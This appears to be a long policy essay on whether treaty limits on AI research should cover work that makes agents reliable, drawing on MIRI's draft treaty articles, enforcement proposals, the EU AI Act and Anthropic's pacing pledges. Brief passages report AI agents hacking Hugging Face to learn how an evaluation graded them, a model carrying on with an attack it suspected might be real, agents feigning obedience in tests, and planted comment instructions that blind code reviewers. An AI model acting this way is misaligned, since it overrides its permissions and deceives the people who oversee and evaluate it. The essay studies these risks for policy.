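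Waymo's history also supports the opposing argument, that making agents reliable can raise risk by making them more capable. The company first made its cars dependable within a small, sunny part of suburban Phoenix. It could then put them on the road, where they gathered data that simulators couldn't supply, and it used that data to train cars that could drive in harder places. Taxis that drive better in the rain don't threaten human control of AI, but the same cycle could operate with agents that write software.

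Agents that report doubt reduce risk only if they doubt the right thing and someone acts on the report. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real and carried on. Many agents don't raise doubts at all. Skorburg cites a test in which success rates collapsed when a task left out something a sensible employee would ask about, because the agents didn't ask. Better calibration might therefore do little to reduce catastrophic risk until developers also train agents to stop and ask.

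The evidence is better for staying within instructions, since Mythos 5 usually stopped at once when reminded of its limits. But this lowers risk only if whoever gives the instructions means well. Good behaviour in tests also can't prove good behaviour elsewhere. In their Asterisk statement, both camps expect AI to remain misaligned in ways that evaluations often miss. They advise people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to limit its power accordingly, however well it performs.

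The remaining benefit is better tools for safety research. Carlsmith puts great weight on AI that does alignment research, because human researchers are few and slow. He thinks an agreement restraining capabilities should allow for this work, including the computing power and access to capable models it needs. Otherwise the agreement might delay capabilities without letting anyone use the extra time well.

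Agents dependable enough to help with safety research can also work on capabilities, so whether they lower risk depends on which kind of research gains more. A program can often score a capability experiment, but only an expert can judge whether an argument for a system's safety is sound. Reliability is most useful where checking takes a lot of work, so dependable agents should help safety research more per task. This is a conjecture, and companies could cancel the advantage by giving most of their agents capability work.

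### Would companies do the work anyway?

Safety researchers sometimes defend their work on reliability by arguing that companies would soon make the same improvements anyway. Paul Christiano partly relied on this argument to defend training from human feedback, a safety technique that helped turn chatbots into commercial products. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, quotes his defence and objects that if every safety researcher reasoned this way, many small accelerations would add up.

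The size of the effect is easy to estimate if capability grows exponentially, as the post assumes. Suppose it doubles every year, and one project raises it by 1%. Every later level of capability then arrives earlier by

$$12\ \text{months}\times\log_2(1.01)\approx 5\ \text{days}$$

A hundred such projects bring it forward by about 17 months. Both sides are therefore partly right, since one project hardly matters but a whole field of them might. Very few safety projects, though, would raise capability by as much as 1%. The post also suggests that small early gains compound into large ones. A commenter disagreed, replying that in an exponential model a five-day gain remains five days, and that it disappears if a company would have made the same advance five days later.

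The same critic pointed out that this argument doesn't justify advancing capabilities, because it shows only that the harm is small, and it reduces the benefit researchers can claim just as much. If a company would have cut hallucinations by next spring without outside help, a safety researcher who does it this winter has prevented only a few months of invented facts.

How much companies would improve reliability without outside research probably depends on whether customers notice the result. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that safety will become critical to agents' usefulness, but argues that markets and institutions adapt too slowly to guarantee it. Anthropic's decision to drop the tasks that taught Mythos 5 to accept failure also suggests that companies have a stronger incentive to make agents finish more tasks than to make them give up when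 they should. Outside researchers can contribute most by working on the kinds of reliability that make the product less convenient.

### Dependable agents with bad goals

An agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated and still pursue something harmful. People often treat this as a limit on what reliability research can achieve, but it could also be a reason to fear the research. Skorburg argues that every takeover scenario requires AI reliable enough to carry it out, such as by running a criminal business unnoticed for years or compromising every computer at once. He thinks the current gap between capability and reliability makes such scenarios very unlikely.

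The earlier model of error accumulation shows how much unreliability could protect against long harmful plans. If an agent's accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, accidents per step fall tenfold, but a harmful plan of 1,000 steps becomes about 8,500 times as likely to work. Even if only one agent in a million had such a plan, the added harm could outweigh the harm avoided through fewer accidents.

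The model exaggerates the effect, because a capable agent would correct some of its mistakes and thousands of copies could each try. Unreliability protects people mainly against plans in which one visible failure would alert them. A clumsy attempt at such a plan also serves as a warning. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that such agents became notorious while still far from doing serious harm and "incompetent at hiding their traces".

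Not all reliability work would remove the protection that an agent's unreliability gives against harmful plans. Consistency over long tasks would help an agent carry out a harmful plan as much as a useful one. Giving a supervisor accurate confidence scores would help a harmful agent less, although an agent that knows its own limits can also choose better when to act. Training agents to obey their operators works against harmful plans if the obedience is genuine. If agents only pretend to obey during tests, the training may increase the risk by encouraging the testers to remove their checks.

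### Could holding reliability back make later change more sudden?

Christiano also argued for improving AI's usefulness now because, if safety researchers hold such work back, people will underestimate what AI can do, and change will be faster and more abrupt when they find out. Researchers call this untapped ability an overhang. Cotra and Narayanan touched on a related worry. Narayanan objected to safety measures that keep the world entirely out of a dangerous state, because when they fail, they fail all at once, before anyone has built defences against milder versions of the problem.

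Low reliability could create a large overhang of unused ability. Under the earlier model with a falling failure rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has a 90% horizon of about 1.2 hours. A breakthrough that closed this gap today would let people hand over tasks about 26 hours longer. If both horizons doubled three times before the breakthrough, it would add about 207 hours. If an agreement stopped capability from growing before then, it would still add only 26. Restricting reliability while capability grows would therefore store up the most ability.

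Historical cases offer modest support for the overhang argument. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes the land speed record. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the Second World War, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. A jet car first broke the record in 1963, and rapid progress followed. However, few people had much money at stake in the record, and someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner if it had mattered more. Dependable agents are worth a great deal, so companies are unlikely to choose to leave an improvement unused for long, but a legal ban could force them to and so create an overhang.

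The argument against closing overhangs early is that doing so is itself a capability advance. Conjecture's example is prompting a model to reason step by step. Only a small circle of hobbyists knew the trick for some years, and once it became public, developers trained their models to use it. Another commenter on the post wrote that closing an overhang early is clearly good under two conditions. Someone must be almost certain to close it eventually, and closing it now must not attract extra investment or lead to further discoveries. Improvements in agents' reliability easily meet the first condition as long as companies are free to work on them. They probably fail the second, because products that work attract investors.

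### One researcher's project and a rule for everyone

Arguments that should influence a researcher's choice of project can be irrelevant to a treaty, because a treaty changes what everyone else does. Carlsmith illustrates this with two countries and invented numbers. The risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Getting there first therefore lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival is rushing, but raises it by 40 if the rival holds back. "They would do it anyway" can be a sound reason to rush when the rival is rushing, but it doesn't help decide whether both countries should agree to stop.

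| Argument | For a researcher choosing a project | For a binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Companies would do the work anyway | Shrinks both the harm and the benefit; favours work that companies neglect | No reason for an exemption, since the rule binds companies too |
| Dependable agents can have bad goals | Favours work that would also restrain a hostile agent | A reason to treat kinds of reliability work differently |
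| Holding back stores up ability | Little weight, because one person holds back very little | Great weight if capability keeps growing, little if the rule stops that too |
| Revenue pays for larger training runs | Little weight for most single projects | Little weight if a compute cap works |
| Agents speed up AI research | Depends on how easily developers could use the results | The main argument for restriction, because faster research erodes the cap |

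A restriction can do harm even when everyone obeys it. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year, and puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, he thinks delaying it is worthwhile as long as each year of delay cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Delaying reliability research should do far less harm than delaying superintelligence, since dependable agents wouldn't end death. But it would also reduce risk by less, and nobody yet knows how much less. The effect on the speed of AI research is the quantity in the table most worth measuring.

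A sensible restriction on reliability research could become harmful if it were poorly enforced. Much of this research consists of algorithms, which inspectors can't count as they count chips. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could enforce limits on computing power for at least a few years, but that being nearly certain no one was secretly working on algorithms would require surveillance he calls "extremely scary". If a ban stopped published research on reliability but laboratories continued in private, they would have dependable agents to speed up their own work while the public still had unreliable ones. That is close to the outcome Cotra fears most, in which companies use AI almost entirely to build superintelligence and the rest of the world feels the effects late and all at once.

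## What treaty drafts and existing laws say about reliability work

The best argument for restricting reliability work is that dependable agents could speed up AI research and so make a compute cap less effective. A treaty would have to turn that argument into a rule that inspectors could apply. MIRI has published two drafts of a treaty article that limits research. No government has adopted either draft, and neither mentions reliability. The drafts also differ on whether much of the work described so far would be restricted. Existing laws and policies mostly encourage reliability work, by requiring reliability or paying for it.

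### Why a compute cap needs research limits

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but a compute cap alone would weaken as algorithms improved. They estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, close to the eight-month halving that Carlsmith uses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and colleagues, gives a newer estimate of about a factor of six.

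If the computation needed falls by a factor g each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today, the most the later draft would allow, will take only 10²² after

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}$$

years. That is 4.2 years at threefold and 2.6 years at sixfold. At that point developers would no longer need approval to train it. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would perform 10²² operations in about a week, and in 2025 they cost about $500,000.

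Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports the drafters' concern in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on chips would therefore slow the search for better algorithms too, though nobody knows by how much.

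Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as steady progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals about two years of progress at once. An approach other than deep learning might need far less computation still, and a cap designed around large training runs would not stop it.

These reasons all concern how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. They apply to reliability research only if it increases that capability, and in most of the hallucination experiments it didn't. But the drafters' wording also covers research to which their reasons don't apply.

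### Two versions of Article VIII

MIRI's first draft appeared on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues revised it for their November 2025 report. In the table, ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

| | Book draft | Later draft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent research that advances the frontier of AI capabilities or undermines the treaty | Prevent the development of ASI |
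| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capabilities or the efficiency of "AI development, deployment, or use" | Improvements that would "significantly" raise capabilities toward ASI or "dramatically" cut the computation needed |
| Decentralised training | All such methods, and methods designed for consumer hardware | Methods that would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities or evade the compute limits |
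| Approaches other than machine learning | All research | Research that would "materially advance toward ASI" |
| AI chips | Better designs and manufacturing | The same |
| Express permission | None | Work on specific applications |

The *If Anyone Builds It* draft sets no minimum size for an improvement, so a training method that raised capabilities by 1% would count. The later draft uses adverbs to set a minimum, but it gives no number, and its list of definitions doesn't include them.

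The later draft also encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and robots for particular tasks, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. Scher and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example of what they want to protect, so they evidently don't think a treaty should stop work that makes a car dependable enough to sell. A separate article would also let regulators exempt self-driving cars from the compute limits.

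Most reliability research is harder to classify. Training a general-purpose model to admit ignorance, for example, isn't work on a specific application, so the express permission doesn't cover it. But the later draft restricts only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification, so work that does neither is lawful even without express permission.

The notes to the later draft make this result less clear. Scher and colleagues describe the treaty article there as restricting research that advances "AI capabilities or performance", without the qualifier "materially" or "significantly". They add that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable, including new algorithms for pre-training, post-training and inference (running a finished model). The notes fit the book draft better and may be left over from it. They could still matter, because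 international courts may consult a treaty's drafting history when its text is ambiguous.

### Who would draw the line

Both drafts leave the details to a Research Controls division within the treaty's technical staff. The division would sort restricted research into two classes, Controlled and Banned. Researchers could continue Controlled work under monitoring. Governments would have to prevent Banned research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Neither draft specifies which research belongs in each class.

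If the division classed abstention training as Controlled, a university could continue the experiments described earlier and share its results with inspectors. A Banned classification would stop lecturers from teaching the method, even though anyone can read about it in published papers.

The division could also change the categories later. Under *Article III* of the If Anyone Builds It book draft, the head of the treaty organisation could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, for a limited time, if waiting posed a security risk. The later draft includes a similar power, limited to 30 days. Keeping a change in place longer would require approval from a council that acts by consensus and initially consists of the United States and China. Either country could therefore let an emergency restriction on a profitable reliability method lapse by withholding approval.

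In an online discussion of the later draft, a reader summarised the approach as a committee that decides what counts as research toward general AI and bans it. The reader expected the committee to face heavy pressure to restrict less. One of the drafters replied that the team had no good answers yet on the details of Article VIII.

Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for leaving such decisions to officials. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, and officials decide what to release. The United States also used its arms export rules to hold back the private development and use of cryptography until 1996. The cryptography precedent shows that a government can restrict a field of software research for years. But the restrictions also held back a technology that protects ordinary people's data, and restricting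 reliability research could have a similar drawback.

### Six reliability projects under the drafts

The drafts' wording can be applied to six kinds of project: abstention training, a confidence estimator, resistance to planted instructions, a voting scaffold, reinforcement learning on long tasks, and a reliability benchmark. The drafts name none of these projects, so the verdicts below are interpretations, though two have fairly direct support in the text. *Article II* of the If Anyone Builds It draft defines "methods used to create frontier models" to include reinforcement learning algorithms and to exclude methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting.

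That exclusion applies to the voting scaffold, which only makes repeated calls to an unchanged model. The later draft's article doesn't cover the scaffold either, because the article covers methods for training general-purpose systems. The notes would cover it, since voting is an inference algorithm. The book draft would apply again if a laboratory used the scaffold's correct answers to train a new model, because that draft's definition includes generating data.

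**Reinforcement learning on long tasks** is the clearest case for restriction. The book draft covers it because it changes the model's parameters and helps agents finish more tasks. The later draft covers it if the gain is significant, but has no test a regulator could use to decide whether the gains Zhu and colleagues measured in small models are a significant step toward superintelligence.

Training a model in **abstention** or **resistance to planted instructions** also changes its parameters, but it barely changed scores on capability tests. Under the book draft, whether these two kinds of training count therefore depends on what "efficiency" means. If it means human labour saved, both probably count, because a company could use the model with fewer checks. If it means computation per answer, the results are arbitrary. Abstention training might count because "I don't know" is a short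 answer, while adding a Brier penalty to the reward would not, because it made one model's answers 2.7 times as long.

The later draft's article probably doesn't restrict either project, but its notes might, because a model that resists more attacks has better "performance" in the ordinary sense of the word.

A **confidence estimator** could be a small separate model that rates the agent's answers. The book draft would probably not restrict this design, because it would leave the agent's parameters unchanged. Training the agent to rate its own answers would raise the same question about "efficiency" as abstention training. Either design could give a company the same confidence scores and let it remove the same checks.

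A reliability benchmark isn't a method for creating models. Inspectors under the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also need tests, because Article XIII would let them evaluate models to decide whether the treaty's limits need revision. But a benchmark with an automatic checker can also be used to train models. Adapting its tasks for training could bring the work under the draft treaty, which also covers curating data.

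| Project | Book draft | Later draft: article | Later draft: notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention training | Depends on "efficiency" | Allowed | Restricted if "performance" includes fewer errors |
| Separate confidence estimator | Probably allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| Resistance to planted instructions | Depends on "efficiency" | Allowed | Restricted if "performance" includes resisting attacks |
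| Voting scaffold | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks | Restricted | Restricted if the gain is significant | Restricted |
| Reliability benchmark | Allowed unless used for training | Allowed | Probably allowed |

The book draft allows the voting scaffold, which greatly extended what a system could do, but might not allow two training methods that barely changed capability. A rule about parameters is easy to apply, but it classifies research by technique rather than effect.

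The exemption for scaffolds also permits the kind of reliability work that could most weaken a compute cap, because a scaffold could make existing models more dependable at AI research without any training. Scher and colleagues recognise the general danger and want an agreement in place before anyone trains a model that can automate much AI research. They judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to be a problem. That judgement needs revisiting, given how often OpenAI's agents now finish its researchers' tasks unaided.

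The compute limits would seldom affect reliability experiments. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token and then training on it takes about eight operations per parameter. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 20,000 questions, with 16 answers to each and 250 tokens per answer, would therefore take about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly a two-thousandth of the amount that would require approval. Whether experiments of this size are legal would depend only on Article VIII.

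The later draft would also limit runs above 10²² operations to techniques on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist, and require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Researchers could therefore lawfully develop a new way to reduce hallucination, but no one could use it in a run that large until officials listed it.

### Enforcing limits on research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) discusses how to enforce restrictions but leaves open which research to restrict. It lists 28 possible mechanisms, from rewards for whistleblowers to AI programs that review a laboratory's code. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at finding secret projects, and automated review to be best for laboratories the authorities already know about.

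Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. The later draft would let anyone own 16 such chips without monitoring. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

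A ban could still work fairly well without catching everyone. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. If progress slowed in proportion, the 4.2 years calculated above would become 42 years at 10% of the effort. This estimate is very rough, since the remaining researchers might choose the most promising ideas, and AI agents could do much of the work that people had stopped doing.

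Enforcement could also catch reliability work that the drafters meant to allow. Scher gives an example of what an automated reviewer might report: "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research". A Brier penalty in the reward would have fitted that description when researchers first tried it. Another mechanism tests models for unexplained gains in capability. If a developer made an agent more consistent by lawful means, the agent's time horizon could rise and the test could flag it as it would a secret advance, though Scher treats such a result only as grounds for further investigation.

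A developer could avoid some of these false alarms by registering its research plans in advance. Scher points out that this requires predicting what the research will lead to, which is inherently hard. Both of MIRI's drafts allow for surprises by requiring each country to set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries. If a project on hallucination unexpectedly made a model much better at reasoning, the researchers would have to report it.

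Researchers could come under surveillance even for lawful reliability work. *Article IX* of the If Anyone Builds It draft suggests interviewing people who work in areas close to restricted research and tracking their employment and whereabouts. It would also place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted ones. The later draft drops "whereabouts" but keeps the rest. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

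On the other hand, inspectors would also depend on reliability research. An AI program that reviews code is no use if instructions planted in a comment can make it report nothing. Scher lists resistance to such manipulation among the requirements for automated review. A treaty that banned work on planted instructions could therefore weaken its own enforcement.

Inspectors would also find a simple rule easier to enforce than a precise one. If a treaty banned all new training, they would only have to tell training from inference, which use chips differently. Any exemption for reliability work, such as abstention training, would make enforcement harder even if the work were harmless, because inspectors would have to find out what each training run was for. Scher notes that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be hard to enforce by watching chips alone.

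### Laws and policies that ask for reliability

The European Union's AI Act makes reliability a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions, make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and protect it against manipulation, including inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article also requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness.

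These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent isn't on the Act's high-risk list.

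Article 15 gives companies a reason to work on only some of the six projects, including resistance to manipulation and benchmarks. It doesn't mention calibration or abstention. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and confidence scores that flag doubtful cases could make this oversight easier. Article 14 applies however reliable a system is, so a European company couldn't use a good reliability record to justify removing all human oversight. In high-risk uses, better reliability would therefore lead to less autonomy than the five-premise argument assumes.

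The Act regulates products. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and most research and testing done before a product reaches the market. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as testing and incident reporting. MIRI's later draft would ban training at a tenth of that level.

A country could probably obey both the Act and a treaty that restricted reliability research. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems depend partly on the generally acknowledged state of the art, so if a treaty stopped reliability methods from improving, the legal standard would stop rising too. But European regulators would then have to accept systems with faults that researchers might otherwise have learned to fix.

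The United States has instead used policy and funding. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommends a research programme on interpretability (explaining how models reach their outputs), control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The plan argues that AI systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake because they are hard to predict, and that breakthroughs in these three research areas would therefore let the country use AI more fully. This reasoning is close to the first three premises of the argument for restriction, but the plan treats slow adoption as a problem to solve and doesn't consider whether wider use might be dangerous.

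The plan is not a law, and a government worried enough to sign MIRI's agreement would presumably have changed its policy. If it hadn't, the military would want the results of robustness research, so the American veto over the treaty's technical staff would make a lasting ban on that research unlikely.

Laws aimed at the most advanced models also let developers choose their research topics. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the same measures recur in American state bills and international rules, including a written safety framework, public disclosure of it and an assessment of the model's risks. A developer could take all of these measures while working on any of the six projects.

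The US government has also restricted finished models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials acted because of what the models could do, so they didn't have to decide whether the research behind them was safety or capability work.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

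"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the letter, and that it calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Unlike MIRI's drafts, the letter restricts no research, but it asks for the means to slow AI development later, which could include verification methods like Scher's.

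Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable but proposes legislation built on five principles:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies
- speed limits on AI that improves itself
- control over the pace of frontier development

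The speed limit would restrict research differently from MIRI's drafts. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Researchers could still work on any topic with older models or without AI. The rule therefore directly addresses the danger that dependable agents will speed up AI research, without banning work that makes agents dependable.

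Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will keep it out of any research "aimed at improving the capabilities" of later models, according to the pledge quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic is also delaying the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

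Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the pledge to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a precipice. This criticism has some force. If AI reaches a critical level six generations of Claude after it starts improving itself, as Häggström supposes, six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and less if Anthropic used each wait for work it had to do anyway. The legal version would add between 12 and 18 months over six generations.

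Even a two-week wait means deciding how to classify reliability work, because the pledge depends on what research is "aimed at", whereas MIRI's drafts depend on the effect it would have. On a natural reading of the pledge, Anthropic's staff could use a new model on its first day to reduce hallucinations, but not to improve reinforcement learning on long tasks. A project meant to help agents recover from their own mistakes could count as either. Anthropic would decide that for itself, unless its outside evaluators could object.

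## Ways to write the rule, compared

Drafters deciding how to treat reliability work have at least five kinds of rule to choose from:

- a purpose rule, which exempts work meant to make AI safer
- a measured-effect rule, which restricts work that adds too much general capability for the safety it brings
- an autonomy rule, which restricts whatever lets companies use AI without supervision
- a dangerous-ability rule, which restricts only gains in abilities such as automating AI research
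- a licensing rule, which leaves research free and requires a licence for autonomous use

### Exempting work meant for safety

Under a purpose rule, officials would ask researchers why they are doing a project. A treaty could borrow the definition in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), which counts research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. The paper suggests that many safety researchers would agree with this definition, although in practice they often exclude work that meets it.

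An exemption this wide could cover all six reliability projects used to test the treaty drafts. Even reinforcement learning on long tasks can reduce harm, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Officials would have to judge the researchers' sincerity from grant applications, internal messages and interviews.

The same method can also serve two purposes. Suppose a university wants to protect patients, so it rewards a model for saying "I don't know", and a company uses the same reward to sell more subscriptions. The university is exempt and the company isn't, even though their models are equally dependable. The company could also easily claim the exemption by saying, perhaps truthfully, that it wants to protect patients too.

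Good intentions don't prevent harmful uses either. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. It still opposes halting their research, because badly aligned models have already harmed people and mistakes will matter more as AI acts with less oversight.

The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts chemicals intended for permitted purposes, as long as their types and quantities fit those purposes. Inspectors can check the quantity of a chemical by weighing it, but they have no similar check for an algorithm, because one copy is enough for any purpose.

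### Measuring the balance between safety and capability

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) want researchers to demonstrate a safety benefit instead of asserting one. They recommend measuring both how much a method improves a safety score, such as resistance to attack, and how much it changes scores that track general capability, such as accuracy at classifying images. They advise cautious researchers to avoid capabilities externalities, which are gains in general capability that come as a side effect of safety research.

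Hendrycks and Mazeika's example is anomaly detection, which means recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it without making a model much more accurate. They also divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and suggest that safety researchers work on the last two.

A treaty could turn this advice into a rule. Researchers would submit both measurements, and inspectors could repeat them. The measurements are far better evidence than a stated motive, and several of the reliability methods described earlier would pass this test. For example, training GPT-5-Mini to rank instructions by source made it more robust and left its science score unchanged.

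Hendrycks and Mazeika also provide a checklist, which leads to a different answer for the same project. One of its questions is whether the work advances any of a long list of general goals, including reasoning, planning, efficiency and "executing clear instructions". Someone who trains a model to follow its operator's rules would have to tick that box, even if no capability score had changed. According to the checklist's instructions, no single answer is decisive. That is sensible advice for researchers, but it would leave a regulator without a rule.

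Researchers fill in the checklist themselves, and the completed examples show how much discretion this gives them. One project tested whether agents behave morally in text adventure games, and its researchers also made a widely used software library more efficient. The completed checklist lists this as a contribution to capabilities research, but the box is left unticked because it was a minor part of the work. Another example covers adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately altered images. Other researchers had used the method to improve language models, but the box is again left unticked, on the grounds that this was a one-off gain and not part of the original paper. Both decisions are defensible, but a company's lawyers could use similar reasoning to defend many others.

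### Two agents with the same average

Inspectors' own measurements would remove that discretion, but the treaty would still have to specify which score represents capability. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy can't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. For example, an agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same accuracy as one that succeeds half the time on every task.

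| Score | Agent A | Agent B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% | None |
| pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) | 97% | 50% | Large loss |
| pass^5 (five successes in five attempts) | 3% | 50% | Large gain |
| Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)² | 0 | 1 | Large gain |

A method that turns A into B therefore counts as a loss of capability, no change or a large gain, depending on the score. Each score is right for some uses. A programmer with automatic tests would prefer A, and a shop would prefer B for refunds. If a clerk checks one trial of each kind of request, the shop learns which half B can handle and can leave those requests to it, but no amount of testing will find a request that the shop can safely leave to A.

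A regulator could always use pass@k with many attempts, which comes close to measuring the hardest tasks an agent can ever do. Turning A into B would then count as safety work. But this choice decides the dispute in advance, because the argument for restricting reliability work is about gains like B's advantage over A.

Smaller choices matter too. If testers estimate p from five runs per task, as Rabanser's team did, A's outcome consistency will average 0.2 instead of 0, because luck makes some tasks look more consistent than they are. The scale can also decide the result. Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in nines:

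$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

so 90% is one nine and 99% is two. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy per step adds one nine, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%. In the simple model of error accumulation, either gain makes the longest feasible task about ten times as long. A treaty that restricted gains of more than five percentage points would restrict the first and allow the second.

The treaty would also have to specify a baseline, because whether a project counts as capability research can depend on what its model is compared with. The model that Damani and colleagues trained with a Brier penalty was far more accurate than the untrained model, but slightly less accurate than one trained with the ordinary reward.

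A developer could exploit this by reporting the more convenient baseline, or by reporting tests on which its model already scores near the maximum. It could also split a doubling of capability across 15 projects that each raise it by just under 5%. Inspectors would probably miss many of those steps, since a score of 83% on a 200-question test has a standard error of almost three percentage points. They would have to test for cumulative gains too.

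### Restricting whatever enables unsupervised use

An autonomy rule follows the five-premise argument most closely. If the danger comes from companies that stop checking their agents, the rule should cover research that leads them to stop. It would restrict both the change from A to B and improvements to confidence scores. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lends the rule some support by suggesting that alignment difficulties may hold back capability, because unsafe or uncontrollable systems are of little use for automated research or deployment.

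An autonomy rule would restrict alignment research in proportion to its success. By contrast, the checklist by Hendrycks and Mazeika counts a large sacrifice of capability or economic value against an approach, because competing developers won't adopt a safety method that requires one. An autonomy rule would penalise the methods they do want to adopt. It might also restrict the detection of trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. The completed checklist for trojan detection includes a warning that reliable detection could make armed forces trust AI more, and an autonomy rule might restrict the work for that reason.

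Officials would need evidence from workplaces, which would come too late. The refund-team experiment described earlier would take six months, and by then the company would already be using the method. Officials would therefore have to predict which methods lead to less checking, and almost any improvement might do so in some workplace. Insurance against agents' errors could also reduce checking, even though it isn't AI research.

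Companies could evade the rule by keeping a reviewer who approves hundreds of decisions an hour without reading them. The rule would also miss some of the most worrying work. If a closely supervised model helps its developer find a much more efficient training method, the compute cap is weaker even though no model has gained autonomy.

### Restricting gains in automating AI research

A narrower rule could cover only the abilities that most endanger a compute cap. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a work-in-progress note that the philosopher William MacAskill published in January 2026, takes this approach. MacAskill worries most about AI's ability to do AI research. Once AI fully automates that research, people could go very quickly from systems that are easy to control to a superintelligence that may not be.

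MacAskill would give an international project a monopoly on training runs that exceed a compute threshold and aim to build AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes.

The note describes two ways to write the rule. Under a permission system, a company would have to apply before any run above the threshold. It would have to be trusted, accept oversight and agree not to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. Under a prohibition, companies would not have to apply, but it would be illegal to make a large model that meaningfully improved this automation. MacAskill calls the first more restrictive and the second riskier.

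Only a few companies could afford such runs, so the project could audit a model's abilities at regular intervals during training or place supervisors inside the company. MacAskill concedes that the law may not be able to specify the prohibited abilities precisely, but argues that it can't list every condition for financial fraud either. A reader asked how anyone would clearly define AI that can meaningfully do AI research. The fraud comparison only partly answers this, because a fraudster usually knows he is deceiving someone, while a developer may not know whether a new model will speed up research until its researchers try it.

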